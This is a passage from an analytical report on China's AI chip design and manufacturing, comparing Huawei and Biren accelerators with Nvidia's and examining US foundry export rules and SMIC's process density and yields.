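Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later studied the technical documents for the 910 and for more than 20 servers built with Ascend chips. It calls Huawei a "fast follower" in AI chip design and judges that the 910 was similar to the A100 on paper but fell short in practice. One probable reason is the design of its cores, which each had a single vector unit that CSET suspects was too slow to keep up with the matrix unit. Huawei's engineers knew of this risk, since their slides discuss how to balance the two, and they put two vector units in each core of the next chip.

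Hong and Xu report that in Biren's published benchmarks, the BR100 ran five AI models 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast as an A100, with an average of about 2.6. The BR100's peak speed is 3.3 times the A100's, so even in tests that Biren chose and ran, the share of peak speed it reached was about a fifth lower than the A100's.

Killian, in *Chinese Chip Company Releases 77 Billion Transistor BR100 GPU*, noted that Biren had announced a successful test of the BR100 but seemed not to have demonstrated it live. Two months after the Hot Chips talk, new US export rules interrupted Biren's production at TSMC, and the BR100 never became a volume product. A chip that works in the laboratory can still have faults that appear only when thousands of them run for months. So although the BR100 is good evidence that a Chinese team can design a very dense matrix engine, it is weak evidence that the team can design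 a dependable product.

The 910 did reach customers, including data centres affiliated with the Chinese government, before Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020. It is therefore the more convincing of the two cases, although its numbers are less impressive.

### Huawei's later 7 nm chips

Huawei's next chip was the 910B, which first appeared in technical documents in 2022. Its fastest version has a peak of 400 TFLOPS, compared with 320 for the fastest version of the original 910. CSET traced the 80 TFLOPS of improvement to three sources:

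- 40 came from a higher clock rate.
- 20 came from the second vector unit in each core.
- 20 came from a change in accounting, because Huawei had started to count the vector units towards the peak.

Throughput rose 18%, from 340 to 400 TFLOPS, when counted the same way for both chips. By comparison, Nvidia tripled its 16-bit peak between the A100 and the H100.

McGuire ranks the 910B and its two-die successor, the 910C, among the most powerful chips ever made at 7 nm, a generation Nvidia moved on from after the A100. But Huawei achieved this largely by using more silicon. Counting only compute dies, the original 910 delivered 0.56 TFLOPS per mm², the 910B delivers 0.60 and the 910C 0.59. SMIC's manufacturing can't fully explain this small gain in performance per area, because TSMC made nearly three million dies for the 910B and 910C after an intermediary ordered them on Huawei's behalf.

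Power would be a useful check, but the published figure for the 910C is doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales up* gives 350 watts, which works out to 2.2 TFLOPS per watt, compared with 1.4 for the H100. This contradicts the same article's statement that the 910C is less efficient than the H100.

Between 2020 and 2022, Nvidia's chips improved more than TSMC's manufacturing process did. The H100, with a die of 814 mm², delivers about 1.2 TFLOPS per mm², 3.2 times the A100's figure. TSMC's newer process increased transistor density by a factor of about 1.6. The remaining factor of two came from Nvidia's own work and a 75% higher power budget. Huawei matched Nvidia on paper in 2020, but by 2022 it was further behind than the difference in process explains.

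### Xiaomi's phone processor

Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that went on sale in May 2025, is the best recent example outside AI of a Chinese design on a leading process. TSMC makes it on its second-generation 3 nm process, which was newer than the process used for any Nvidia accelerator then on sale. The chip has 19 billion transistors in about 109 mm².

Xiaomi's engineers can evidently turn a complex chip into a layout that works on a leading process. Their phone chip is weaker evidence about accelerator design. Xiaomi licensed the main processor and graphics cores from Arm, the British design company, and a phone chip needs neither HBM nor fast links to thousands of other chips. Its die is also small and draws only a few watts, so it avoids many of the power and cooling problems of an 800 mm² accelerator.

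### Splitting today's gap

For the current chips, the same kind of arithmetic can split the B300's lead over the Ascend 950DT into three factors that multiply together: how much logic silicon each chip has, how densely the process packs transistors, and whatever is left. Nobody seems to have published such a split, so the one below is a rough, original calculation from published specifications.

For area, the B300's two maximum-size dies come to about 1,700 mm², and the 950DT's two compute dies to about 800 mm².

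The right density comparison for SMIC is with the B300's process, TSMC's 5 nm-family 4NP, rather than Rubin's denser N3P. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* measured the original 5 nm process at 137.6 million transistors per mm², and TechPowerUp (2024) reports a 6% improvement for N4P, the closest variant to 4NP with a published figure. N4P would therefore have about 146 million transistors per mm², compared with 113 million for SMIC.

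| | At FP4 | At FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, B300 against 950DT (PFLOPS) | 13.5 against 2 | 4.5 against 1 |
| Total gap | 6.75 times | 4.5 times |
| Logic area | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Transistor density | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Remainder | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |

Die area and transistor density together account for a factor of about 2.7 in the performance gap between the B300 and the 950DT, and both depend mainly on manufacturing. Huawei chose the smaller dies, but probably because of SMIC's yields. Even if Huawei's engineers closed the rest of the gap through better design, the 950DT would reach about 1.6 PFLOPS at FP8, and the B300 would still be 2.7 times as fast.

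It would be a mistake to read the remainder as a measure of design skill, because it mixes several things.

The remaining gap is 1.5 times as large at FP4 as at FP8 because Nvidia designed the B300 to run FP4 at three times its FP8 speed, while Huawei's 950DT runs it at twice. In exchange, according to Tom's Hardware, the B300 lost some of the B200's 64-bit speed and most of its 8-bit integer speed, which fell from 4.5 PFLOPS to 0.3. Huawei could make a similar trade on SMIC's process, but it wouldn't help customers whose models run at 8 bits.

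The B300 can draw 1,400 watts. Huawei rates the Atlas 350, a card with the 950PR version of the chip, at under 600 watts, according to Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware. Some of the B300's lead therefore comes from using more power. But the 950 is also less efficient. At FP8, the card delivers about 1.3 TFLOPS per watt at its 600-watt limit, compared with 3.2 for the B300. Part of that efficiency gap comes from SMIC's manufacturing process rather than the chip's design.

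The 950DT reaches 2 PFLOPS only with 36 working cores. Lockwood lists cheaper grades with some cores switched off, leaving 32 or 28, and Huawei's system pages suggest that many customers get these. Huawei's eight-chip server totals 12.48 PFLOPS at FP4, or 1.56 per chip, which matches the 28-core grade. Its 64-chip cabinet works out to 1.78 per chip, which matches the 32-core grade. For the chips in the smaller server, the remainder rises to 3.2 at FP4 and 2.0 at FP8. Chipmakers usually sell such grades because some cores on a die are defective, which is also a manufacturing issue.

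**Architecture.** Huawei's published rates for the full 36-core chip are 547 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 1,034 at FP8 and 2,007 at FP4. These include about 60 TFLOPS from the vector units in each format, so the matrix units alone deliver about 487 TFLOPS at 16 bits. Thirty-six copies of the 2019 matrix unit would deliver the same at 1.65 GHz. If Huawei kept the unit the same size, its 16-bit peak has risen in seven years only through a faster clock and four more cores, even though the 950 has 75% more compute silicon than the 910, on a process at least as dense.

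Huawei used the extra silicon for other things, including 128 MB of shared cache, four times as much as the 910 has. According to Epoch AI, it also used area on hardware for the programming model that CUDA uses, because earlier Ascend chips were hard to program. These choices make sense for a company whose customers complain about software, and for a chip with limited memory bandwidth, where additional matrix cells would often sit idle. The 950DT has 4 bytes of memory bandwidth for every thousand FP8 operations, and the B300 has 1.8.

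The inputs are uncertain too. The B300's dies may be a little smaller than the maximum, which would increase the remainder. Counting the 950's two input-output dies would also increase it, because Nvidia puts those circuits on the main dies, but Huawei hasn't published their size. According to Wccftech, the fastest version of the B300 reaches 15 PFLOPS at FP4 and 5 at FP8, which raises the remainders to 2.7 and 1.8.

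The H100's 814 mm² die has almost the same area as the 950DT's compute dies, and the H100 is about twice as fast at FP8. Density explains a factor of 1.3. After adjusting for that, Nvidia's 2022 design gets about 1.5 times as much FP8 performance from the same area as Huawei's 2026 design, which is close to the result for the B300.

Adjusted for density in the same way, the BR100's peak BF16 throughput is 20 to 25% higher than the H100's. This suggests that some Chinese designers can pack in arithmetic as tightly as anyone, at least on paper. Huawei either chose not to do this or lacked the power and memory bandwidth to make it worthwhile.

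### Estimates of the lag in years

Public estimates of China's lag range from under two years to four, but they don't all measure the same thing.

In June 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said China was one and a half to two years behind in chip design, the most optimistic widely quoted figure for China. He was then arguing that American firms should be free to sell more chips abroad, and a small gap helped that argument. He separately gave a less favourable assessment of China's ability to manufacture chips.

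SemiAnalysis, the research firm that Dylan Patel founded, wrote in April 2025 that Huawei was a generation behind in chips, which at Nvidia had meant about two years. It was describing a finished product, the 910C, at a time when many of the dies still came from TSMC. With TSMC's help, Huawei's product lag was not much longer than the lag Sacks claimed for design.

Epoch AI's estimate of three to four years is also for finished chips, and it assumes that Huawei depends on SMIC. One of its reference points is the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, which should be the first Huawei chip to approach the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. The estimates of two and four years are therefore compatible, and most of the difference between them could come from losing access to TSMC.

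No precise figure for design alone is available, including from the arithmetic above. On paper, the 910 was nine months ahead of the A100, and the BR100 matched the H100's 16-bit peak in the same year. Yet at 16 bits, the 950DT's density-adjusted speed falls between those of the A100 and the H100, which would make Huawei more than four years late. The measure ranges from a lead to a lag of more than four years depending on the chip, so it mostly reflects what each designer chose to build.

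Sacks's estimate that China lags by up to two years is plausible for the layout and arithmetic of a single chip. The lag is probably longer for a complete accelerator that runs reliably in large numbers, given the 910's disappointing results in practice and the later finding that a 910C reaches only 60% of an H100's performance. Independent tests of the 950DT could narrow the range, especially if they separated time lost to software from time lost to hardware.

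## Which foundries Chinese chip designers may use

Huawei could use the same foundries as Western designers until 2020, and most other Chinese AI chip designers could until October 2022. The United States has since narrowed their access several times. Since 19 November 2026, a Chinese designer has generally needed an American licence to have TSMC or Samsung make a chip at 16 nm or finer.

People who say that foundry access is "shared" may mean different things:

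- Full access: a Chinese designer can order from the same foundry on the same process, with no special limit on the chip.
- Limited access: the designer can use the same foundry, but only for older processes or for chips below a performance limit.
- Domestic access: Chinese designers share a foundry in China, which for advanced chips means SMIC.

Only full access to foundries would rule out manufacturing as a reason for Chinese chips to lag. Access to domestic foundries gives Baidu the same manufacturing options as Huawei, but both still have worse options than Nvidia.

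The table shows what Chinese AI chip designers could lawfully order from TSMC or Samsung without a licence.

| Period | Huawei | Other Chinese designers of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 2020 | Any chip | Any chip |
| September 2020 to October 2022 | Nothing | Any chip |
| October 2022 to January 2025 | Nothing | Any process, but only chips below US performance limits |
| January 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Nothing | At 16 nm and finer, only small chips that the foundry or an approved packaging firm had checked |
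| Since 19 November 2026 | Nothing | Only processes older than 16 nm |

### How American rules bind a foundry in Taiwan

TSMC and Samsung make chips with American equipment and software, and the United States uses that dependence to regulate them. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, a company outside the United States needs an American licence to supply restricted buyers with certain goods made with American technology.

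In May 2020 the US Commerce Department applied such a rule to chips designed by Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments that September. Huawei had released the Ascend 910 the year before and now had no foundry to make more, because Samsung also depended on American equipment and SMIC was not yet producing 7 nm chips in volume.

Other Chinese designers kept full access for two more years, and Biren used it to develop the BR100 at TSMC.

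### Performance limits and the chips designed around them

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted fast AI chips for every buyer in China. A chip needed a licence if it passed both of two thresholds, a score of 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and a link speed of 600 GB/s to other chips, so a designer could avoid the rule by lowering either figure. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. Biren lowered the published link speed of its BR100, which had a TPP of about 16,400, from 640 to 576 GB/s.

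A year later the department dropped link speed from the test and added "performance density", which is the TPP score divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. From October 2023, a data-centre chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800, or if it scored 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A lower tier, for which the seller needed a licence or at least had to notify the government first, began at these levels:

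- a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6
- a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2

Even the 2019 Ascend 910 would fail this test. Its score of 4,096 is below 4,800, but with 624 mm² of silicon, its density is 6.6.

To avoid both tiers, a designer in practice had to keep the score under 2,400, or 150 TFLOPS at 16 bits, and spread that performance over at least 750 mm² of silicon. Nvidia's H100 scores more than six times that limit on a die only slightly larger. The H20, which Nvidia designed in response to the limits, scores 2,368. Reuters reported in June 2024 that two Shanghai designers, MetaX and Enflame, had submitted weaker designs to TSMC in late 2023 to keep their access.

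The 2023 rules also applied to Chinese buyers outside China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by a trade-law firm, lists a worldwide licence requirement for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also lists new warning signs to help foundries recognise restricted designs, including an order for a chip with at least 50 billion transistors and HBM.

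Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads lost all access to foundries outside China because the United States applied foreign direct product rules to them when it put them on the Entity List. Designing slower chips no longer gave them access.

### The Sophgo orders

Performance limits work only if the foundry knows what it is making and for whom. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 the United States added Sophgo to the Entity List.

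SemiAnalysis put the orders at about $500 million of 7 nm wafers, and the usual estimate is that these produced nearly three million dies. The two figures are consistent. At roughly $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Each has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size, or four million in total. Three million working dies would therefore mean a yield of a little over 70%, which is believable for a large die on a mature process.

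Nearly three million dies are enough for almost 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs. By Epoch AI's conversion, those chips would equal more than a million H100s on paper, if Huawei could get enough memory for them and lost none in packaging.

Huawei had no lawful access to TSMC after 2020, but it still had TSMC dies to build with in 2025. Its record since 2020 is therefore a poor guide to what a Chinese designer can do with domestic manufacturing alone. The 910C doesn't prove that China no longer needs foreign foundries, because it is mostly TSMC's work.

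### The foundry rule of January 2025

The US government responded quickly, ordering TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nm or finer. Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued a rule for all foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS presented it as help for foundries and packaging firms that had asked how to comply, but the rule also moved the burden of proof onto them.

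Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes at 16 or 14 nm or finer is a restricted AI chip for data centres. It needs a licence to ship the chip unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

1. The designer has "approved" or "authorised" status.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
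3. A packaging firm on an approved list packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

Packaging matters because a foundry that ships bare dies can't know how many will end up in one product, such as the two-die 910C, whereas the company that assembles the package can see everything in it.

BIS planned to raise the limit for packages without HBM to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The limit for packages with HBM would stay at 30 billion, because a chip with such fast memory is much more likely to be an AI accelerator.

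The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of the process and adding up the results. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors per mm², so 30 billion transistors take up about 330 mm², half the area of a single 910B die. Biren's BR100, with 77 billion transistors, would fail, while Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor, with 19 billion, would pass.

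Passing this test removed only the presumption, and a chip that actually exceeded the 2023 performance limits still needed a licence. A 330 mm² data-centre chip that scores 1,600 has a density of about 4.8, which is already in the restricted range. Together, the two rules therefore limited a Chinese designer who used TSMC's 7 nm process without a licence or advance notice to a score below 1,600, which is a tenth of the H100's and a fifth of the Ascend 950's.

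"Approved" designers are on a government list. According to the Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, the list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek, but no mainland Chinese companies. "Authorised" is a temporary status for designers from Taiwan and countries friendly to the United States. In April 2026, BIS gave these designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which an applicant can count as authorised for 180 days (BIS, 2026).

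Twenty-four packaging firms are approved, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a clause-by-clause account in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews. Six are Korean, including Samsung. 이 writes that the routes based on counting transistors mainly served small and medium-sized designers without approved status. These routes were also the only ones open to a Chinese firm without a licence.

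### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule mainly restricts data centres outside China that rent large amounts of American computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention foundries when it announced the rule (BIS, 2026), and the change for foundries comes third in the official summary. There, the bureau says it is reducing the number of ways to overcome the presumption so that the government gains "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

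For the designers concerned, the rule removes both routes based on counting transistors. Neither the foundry's own check nor an approved packaging firm's check is enough any more, and only approved or authorised status still overcomes the presumption. By 이's account, the change covers a designer if it is located in, or has its ultimate parent's headquarters in, one of these places:

- China, Russia and other countries in three groups that US export rules treat as a concern
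- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule adds because of the risk that chips are diverted through them

The test depends on the ultimate parent, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Europe or Japan. Small designers from Singapore or Brazil with no connection to China lose the same two routes.

Chinese designers can still order chips on processes older than 16 nm, which the presumption has never covered. Morrison Foerster also points to a 30-day grace period for certain shipments that were already in transit. The rule keeps the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which lets companies move restricted chips between countries during production. BIS wrote it for manufacturers outside the embargoed countries, so it is unlikely to help a Chinese designer.

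The remaining option is an individual licence. In a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department kept a "presumption of denial" for companies headquartered in China, which means that it normally refuses their applications (Federal Register, 2026). The rule makes an exception for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 that are already on sale in the United States, for which the department reviews applications case by case. A chip that Baidu designs for its own data centres is not on sale in the United States, so the exception doesn't seem to cover it. The US government may therefore be more willing to let a Chinese company buy an H200 than to let TSMC make a much weaker chip that the company designed itself.

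Even under case-by-case review, chips have been slow to reach Chinese companies. The Chinese business outlet Caixin reported in a 20 November headline that applications for Chinese companies covered 3.4 million chips and approvals covered 879,000, many of which had not yet shipped. These were probably American chips rather than foundry orders, for which no similar count is public.

### What TSMC and Samsung did

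TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and finer unless the customer gets a US licence, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Its guidance generally limits Chinese designers to 28 and 40 nm chips without HBM or advanced packaging, which uses dense wiring to join dies and memory in one unit. TSMC is also checking customers' owners, packaging firms and shipping routes more closely. The company has publicly confirmed only that it will comply with the rules.

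For AI accelerators, being limited to 28 nm is almost the same as having no access to a foundry. Google's first TPU, a 2015 chip made on a 28 nm process without HBM, reached less than a tenth of the Ascend 950's peak 8-bit speed. A designer today could improve on it using the same process, but not tenfold.

Samsung has told some Chinese customers that it will pause deliveries of certain processors while it applies for licences, Caixin reported in *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026). The Financial Times named two of Samsung's Chinese customers, Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. In *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, a Korean account of that story, 박 (2026) cautions that the pause does not cover every chip for these companies and that its size is unconfirmed.

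It is also unclear how much the Chinese designers had been getting. Caixin writes that several Chinese AI chip firms were still using Samsung and TSMC. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements for making those chips. They may have been small chips that passed the transistor check, or larger ones made under another arrangement.

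Morgan Stanley projects that Huawei and Cambricon, which both lost access to TSMC years earlier, will together have about three quarters of the domestic accelerator market in 2026. So at most roughly a quarter of the market could have lawfully depended on TSMC or Samsung this year, and the real share is smaller because Biren and Moore Threads are also on the Entity List. The new rule may be a serious setback for Baidu or ByteDance, but most Chinese accelerators were already outside the system it changed.

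### Arguments for and against the restriction

Supporters see the rule as closing a gap in the existing controls. In a statement on the 2022 and 2023 rules, BIS said the controls aim to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an end to loopholes that China had used "for years". He was talking mainly about remote access to American chips, but supporters can make the same argument about foundries. 이 says the foundry change aims to stop Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia from having AI chips made in South Korea and Taiwan.

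The Sophgo case is the best evidence for this view. TSMC is probably the most capable foundry in the world, yet it made millions of dies that ended up with a company it was not allowed to supply. Foundries have limited means of checking what customers tell them and a financial incentive to believe it. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that, under the new rule, foundries can no longer rely on the specifications customers give them.

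But TSMC took Sophgo's orders before the January 2025 checks existed. The case shows that the older system failed, and is much weaker evidence against the checks that BIS has now removed. If those checks worked, the new rule mainly takes away chips with a tenth of an H100's processing power, but if larger chips were getting through, its effect is much greater. The report that some designers still had 7 nm access is consistent with both possibilities, so the benefit of the rule is hard to judge from public evidence.

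The drawbacks are easier to see, because the presumption covers every logic chip at 16 nm or finer, whatever its purpose. Previously, a Chinese phone company could show that its processor was not an AI chip. Xiaomi's XRING O1, for example, is well under the old transistor limit, but its designer is headquartered in China, so TSMC would need a licence to supply it under the new rule. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expects the US government to approve consumer phone chips, but warns that the wait could disrupt production considerably.

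Cheaper products are affected too. Carmakers and electronics firms still use many chips made at 14 and 16 nm, according to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report. TSMC is also holding back some orders from designers outside China while it checks them. 이's article raises the concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms will lose business.

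Most of this harm could be temporary. If the Commerce Department approves phone and car chips quickly, the only lasting burden is paperwork. If it is slow, Chinese companies have another reason to stop using foreign foundries altogether, even for products unrelated to AI.

Critics can also argue that the rule strengthens the industry it is meant to hold back. Caixin expects the rule to hurt Chinese developers of AI models but help domestic makers of AI chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment. Designers who can't use TSMC will bring their orders and engineering problems to SMIC, and a foundry improves partly by solving such problems with customers. This argument has some force over five or ten years. In the short run, more orders will do little for SMIC because it can't fill the ones it has, and US controls on lithography machines limit how quickly it can expand.

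### How settled the rule is

China has warned the United States of retaliation over the restrictions, according to a Straits Times headline. The rule took effect while President Trump was in Shenzhen for a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and less than two weeks after Washington made a concession in the trade truce. In that concession, BIS extended its suspension of the "50% rule" until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). The 50% rule would apply Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

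The foundry restriction is an "interim final rule", so it is already in force, but BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. Morrison Foerster advises foundries and chip designers to consider raising their concerns, and makers of phone and car chips have an obvious case for an exemption. The Commerce Department could grant one without reopening access for AI chips, for instance by restoring the transistor check, with a lower limit, for packages without HBM.

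A complete reversal is also possible, like the one over chip design software in 2025. Foundry access would be a bigger concession, and any deal that restored only the rules of early November 2026 would still leave Chinese designers with limited access. To regain full access, they would also need the United States to undo the 2022 and 2023 performance limits, and Huawei would need it to undo the 2020 rule too.

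### The domestic foundry

For now, a Chinese company that wants to make a competitive accelerator without a US licence has to use a Chinese foundry. SMIC's best process packs transistors roughly eight times as densely as TSMC's 28 nm process, so SMIC is the better choice. Before 19 November, a designer of small chips might have preferred TSMC's 7 nm process for its higher yields and better-tested design kits.

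TSMC and SMIC have different design rules, so to move a design from TSMC to SMIC, engineers have to redo the physical layout, replace purchased blocks such as memory controllers and link circuits with versions that work on SMIC's process, and verify the chip again. That can easily take a year. Kunlun or ByteDance would then have to compete for wafers with Huawei, which has been working with SMIC since losing access to TSMC in 2020 and is a far larger customer for AI chips.

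## Manufacturing AI chips at SMIC

SMIC's best process packs transistors about as densely as N6, which TSMC brought into production in 2020, and half as densely as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it makes its finest patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, in several steps per layer. The extra steps take time and cause defects. Defects do more harm to AI accelerators than to phone chips, because accelerators have much larger dies.

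### Multiple patterning

The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how closely it can print lines. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and can print a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of about 76 nm in one exposure. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and can print less than half that pitch.

The finest wires in SMIC's N+3 process have a pitch of 32.5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, measured this by taking apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor, and imaging thin slices of it with an electron microscope. The wires are consistent with a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning, which works roughly like this:

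1. SMIC prints lines at a pitch of 130 nm, which is easy for a DUV machine.
2. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line.
3. It removes the original lines. Two strips of film remain for every line, so the pitch is now 65 nm.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on the strips, which halves the pitch again to 32.5 nm.

Quadruple patterning produces only long parallel lines. To turn them into a circuit, SMIC has to cut them, which takes more exposures with more masks. Each exposure must line up with the existing lines to within a few nanometres, because a misplaced cut can break a wire or leave two wires joined. In a patent application, SMIC combines quadruple patterning with these extra exposures. chentfred suggests in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* that the aim is to give designers more freedom in laying out wires rather than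 to fit in more transistors.

The more times each wafer must pass through a DUV machine, the fewer wafers the machine can finish. Suppose a machine exposes 250 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, and each wafer needs 50 passes. The machine can then finish 35,000 wafers a year, or about 2,900 a month. If a finer process needs 60 passes, the same machine finishes a sixth fewer wafers. Additional steps also lower yield. If each one spoiled only 0.5% of the dies, 20 additional steps would spoil almost 10%.

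Multiple patterning is a proven method. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* reports that TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm products without EUV, and predicts that the method could take SMIC to 5 nm and potentially 3 nm. A commercial foundry would probably find such a process too expensive, but the Chinese government may be willing to pay for it.

### SMIC's densities and TSMC's

Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for a budget phone chip made on TSMC's N6. TSMC uses EUV for some layers of N6, so SMIC has slightly exceeded the N6 chip's density with less advanced machines. However, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

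SMIC hasn't published a roadmap for its next processes, so the figures below for N+4 and N+5 are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what it could reach with DUV. The figure for TSMC's A16 is derived from Epoch AI's estimate for two stacked A16 layers. The figure for A14 is based on Epoch AI's forecast that TSMC's density will stay roughly double SMIC's.

| | SMIC process | Density (MTr/mm²) | TSMC process | Density (MTr/mm²) |
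|---|---|---|---|---|
| In production in 2026 | N+3 | 113 | N3P | 224 |
| Expected around 2028 | N+4 | 138 | A16 | more than 250 |
| Expected from 2029 | N+5 | 164 | A14 | about 330 |

The ratio stays near two, but SMIC's lag in years grows. N+3 reached customers in late 2025, five years after TSMC started making N6. N+4 would match TSMC's original 5 nm process, which also dates from 2020. If N+4 first appears in an accelerator in late 2028, as Epoch AI thinks likely, SMIC will be eight years behind on density.

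N+4 should also be a harder step than N+3 was. To reach 138 million, SMIC would have to make its cells (the standard blocks of a few transistors that designers build circuits from) about 13% shorter. One more layer of wiring, or perhaps two, would then need quadruple patterning instead of double. For N+5, SMIC would probably have to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which requires thinning the wafer and aligning patterns on both sides. Huawei also plans to raise density by stacking logic dies.

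### What lower density costs

At half the transistor density, a designer must either use half as many arithmetic cells or pay for twice as much silicon. Signals also take more time and energy to cross a larger circuit.

SMIC's disadvantage in speed and power is larger than its transistor density suggests. Its N+3 process matched the density of TSMC's N6 partly by using small transistors, each with two fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current. TSMC also offers N6 customers a three-fin version, which switches faster but takes more space. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin transistors in Huawei's chip.

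The Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 watts. Apple's low-power core, made on a newer TSMC process, is 20% faster at integer arithmetic and draws 1 watt, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Part of that difference comes from Apple's better core design, but nobody has measured how much. An accelerator like the Ascend 950 runs close to its power limit, so any extra energy per operation reduces how many operations it can do per second.

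### Yield and die size

A simple formula shows why large dies are so difficult for SMIC. Suppose that defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, and that a single defect ruins a die. A die with an area of *A* square centimetres then has *A* × *D* defects on average. Now divide the die into *n* tiny squares. Each has a chance of *AD*/*n* of containing a defect, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *AD*/*n*) to the power *n*. As the squares get smaller, this approaches:

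yield = exp(−*A* × *D*)

Epoch AI applies this kind of model to the Kirin 9020, an earlier Huawei phone processor with a 137 mm² die, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. This implies a defect density of *D* = −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per cm². The table shows results for larger dies at the same defect density on a standard 300 mm wafer, allowing for incomplete dies at the wafer's edge.

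| Die area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone processor) | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 143 | 51 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum) | 12% | 65 | 8 |

These numbers are illustrative, because SMIC doesn't publish its yields, the 70% is an assumption, and defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without defects than the formula predicts. They are still useful for comparison with TSMC. The dies TSMC made for Huawei through Sophgo implied a yield of a little over 70% at 665 mm², or only about 0.05 defects per cm².

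Chipmakers can also save many defective dies by switching off faulty cores, as Huawei seems to do with the cheaper grades of the Ascend 950. If half of a 400 mm² die consists of identical cores and the chip can spare a few of them, only defects in the other half ruin the chip, and the share of usable dies rises from 35% to nearly 60%. For a 665 mm² die, it rises from 18% to a little over 40%.

### Reported yields

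In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C had reached nearly 40%, which made the Ascend line profitable for the first time. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* reports that Huawei was aiming for 60%. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* cites a Bloomberg report that only 20% of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 690 chips work.

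Both figures are compatible with the example. The formula gives a 20% yield for a die of about 620 mm², and 40% is close to the result for a 665 mm² die with spare cores. But such reports rarely state whether a chip with some cores switched off counts as working, or whether the figure includes packaging losses. The 910C figure may also be weaker evidence about SMIC than it seems, because TSMC made many of that chip's dies.

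If 40% is SMIC's true yield at 665 mm² without counting partly defective dies, the defect density is about 0.14 per cm², and a 400 mm² die would yield 58%. That would be a good result for the Ascend 950, but the estimate may be too optimistic because the 950 uses the newer N+3 process, while the 40% figure was reported for N+2. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expects "significant yield challenges" for N+3, mainly because of its finely spaced wires.

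### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

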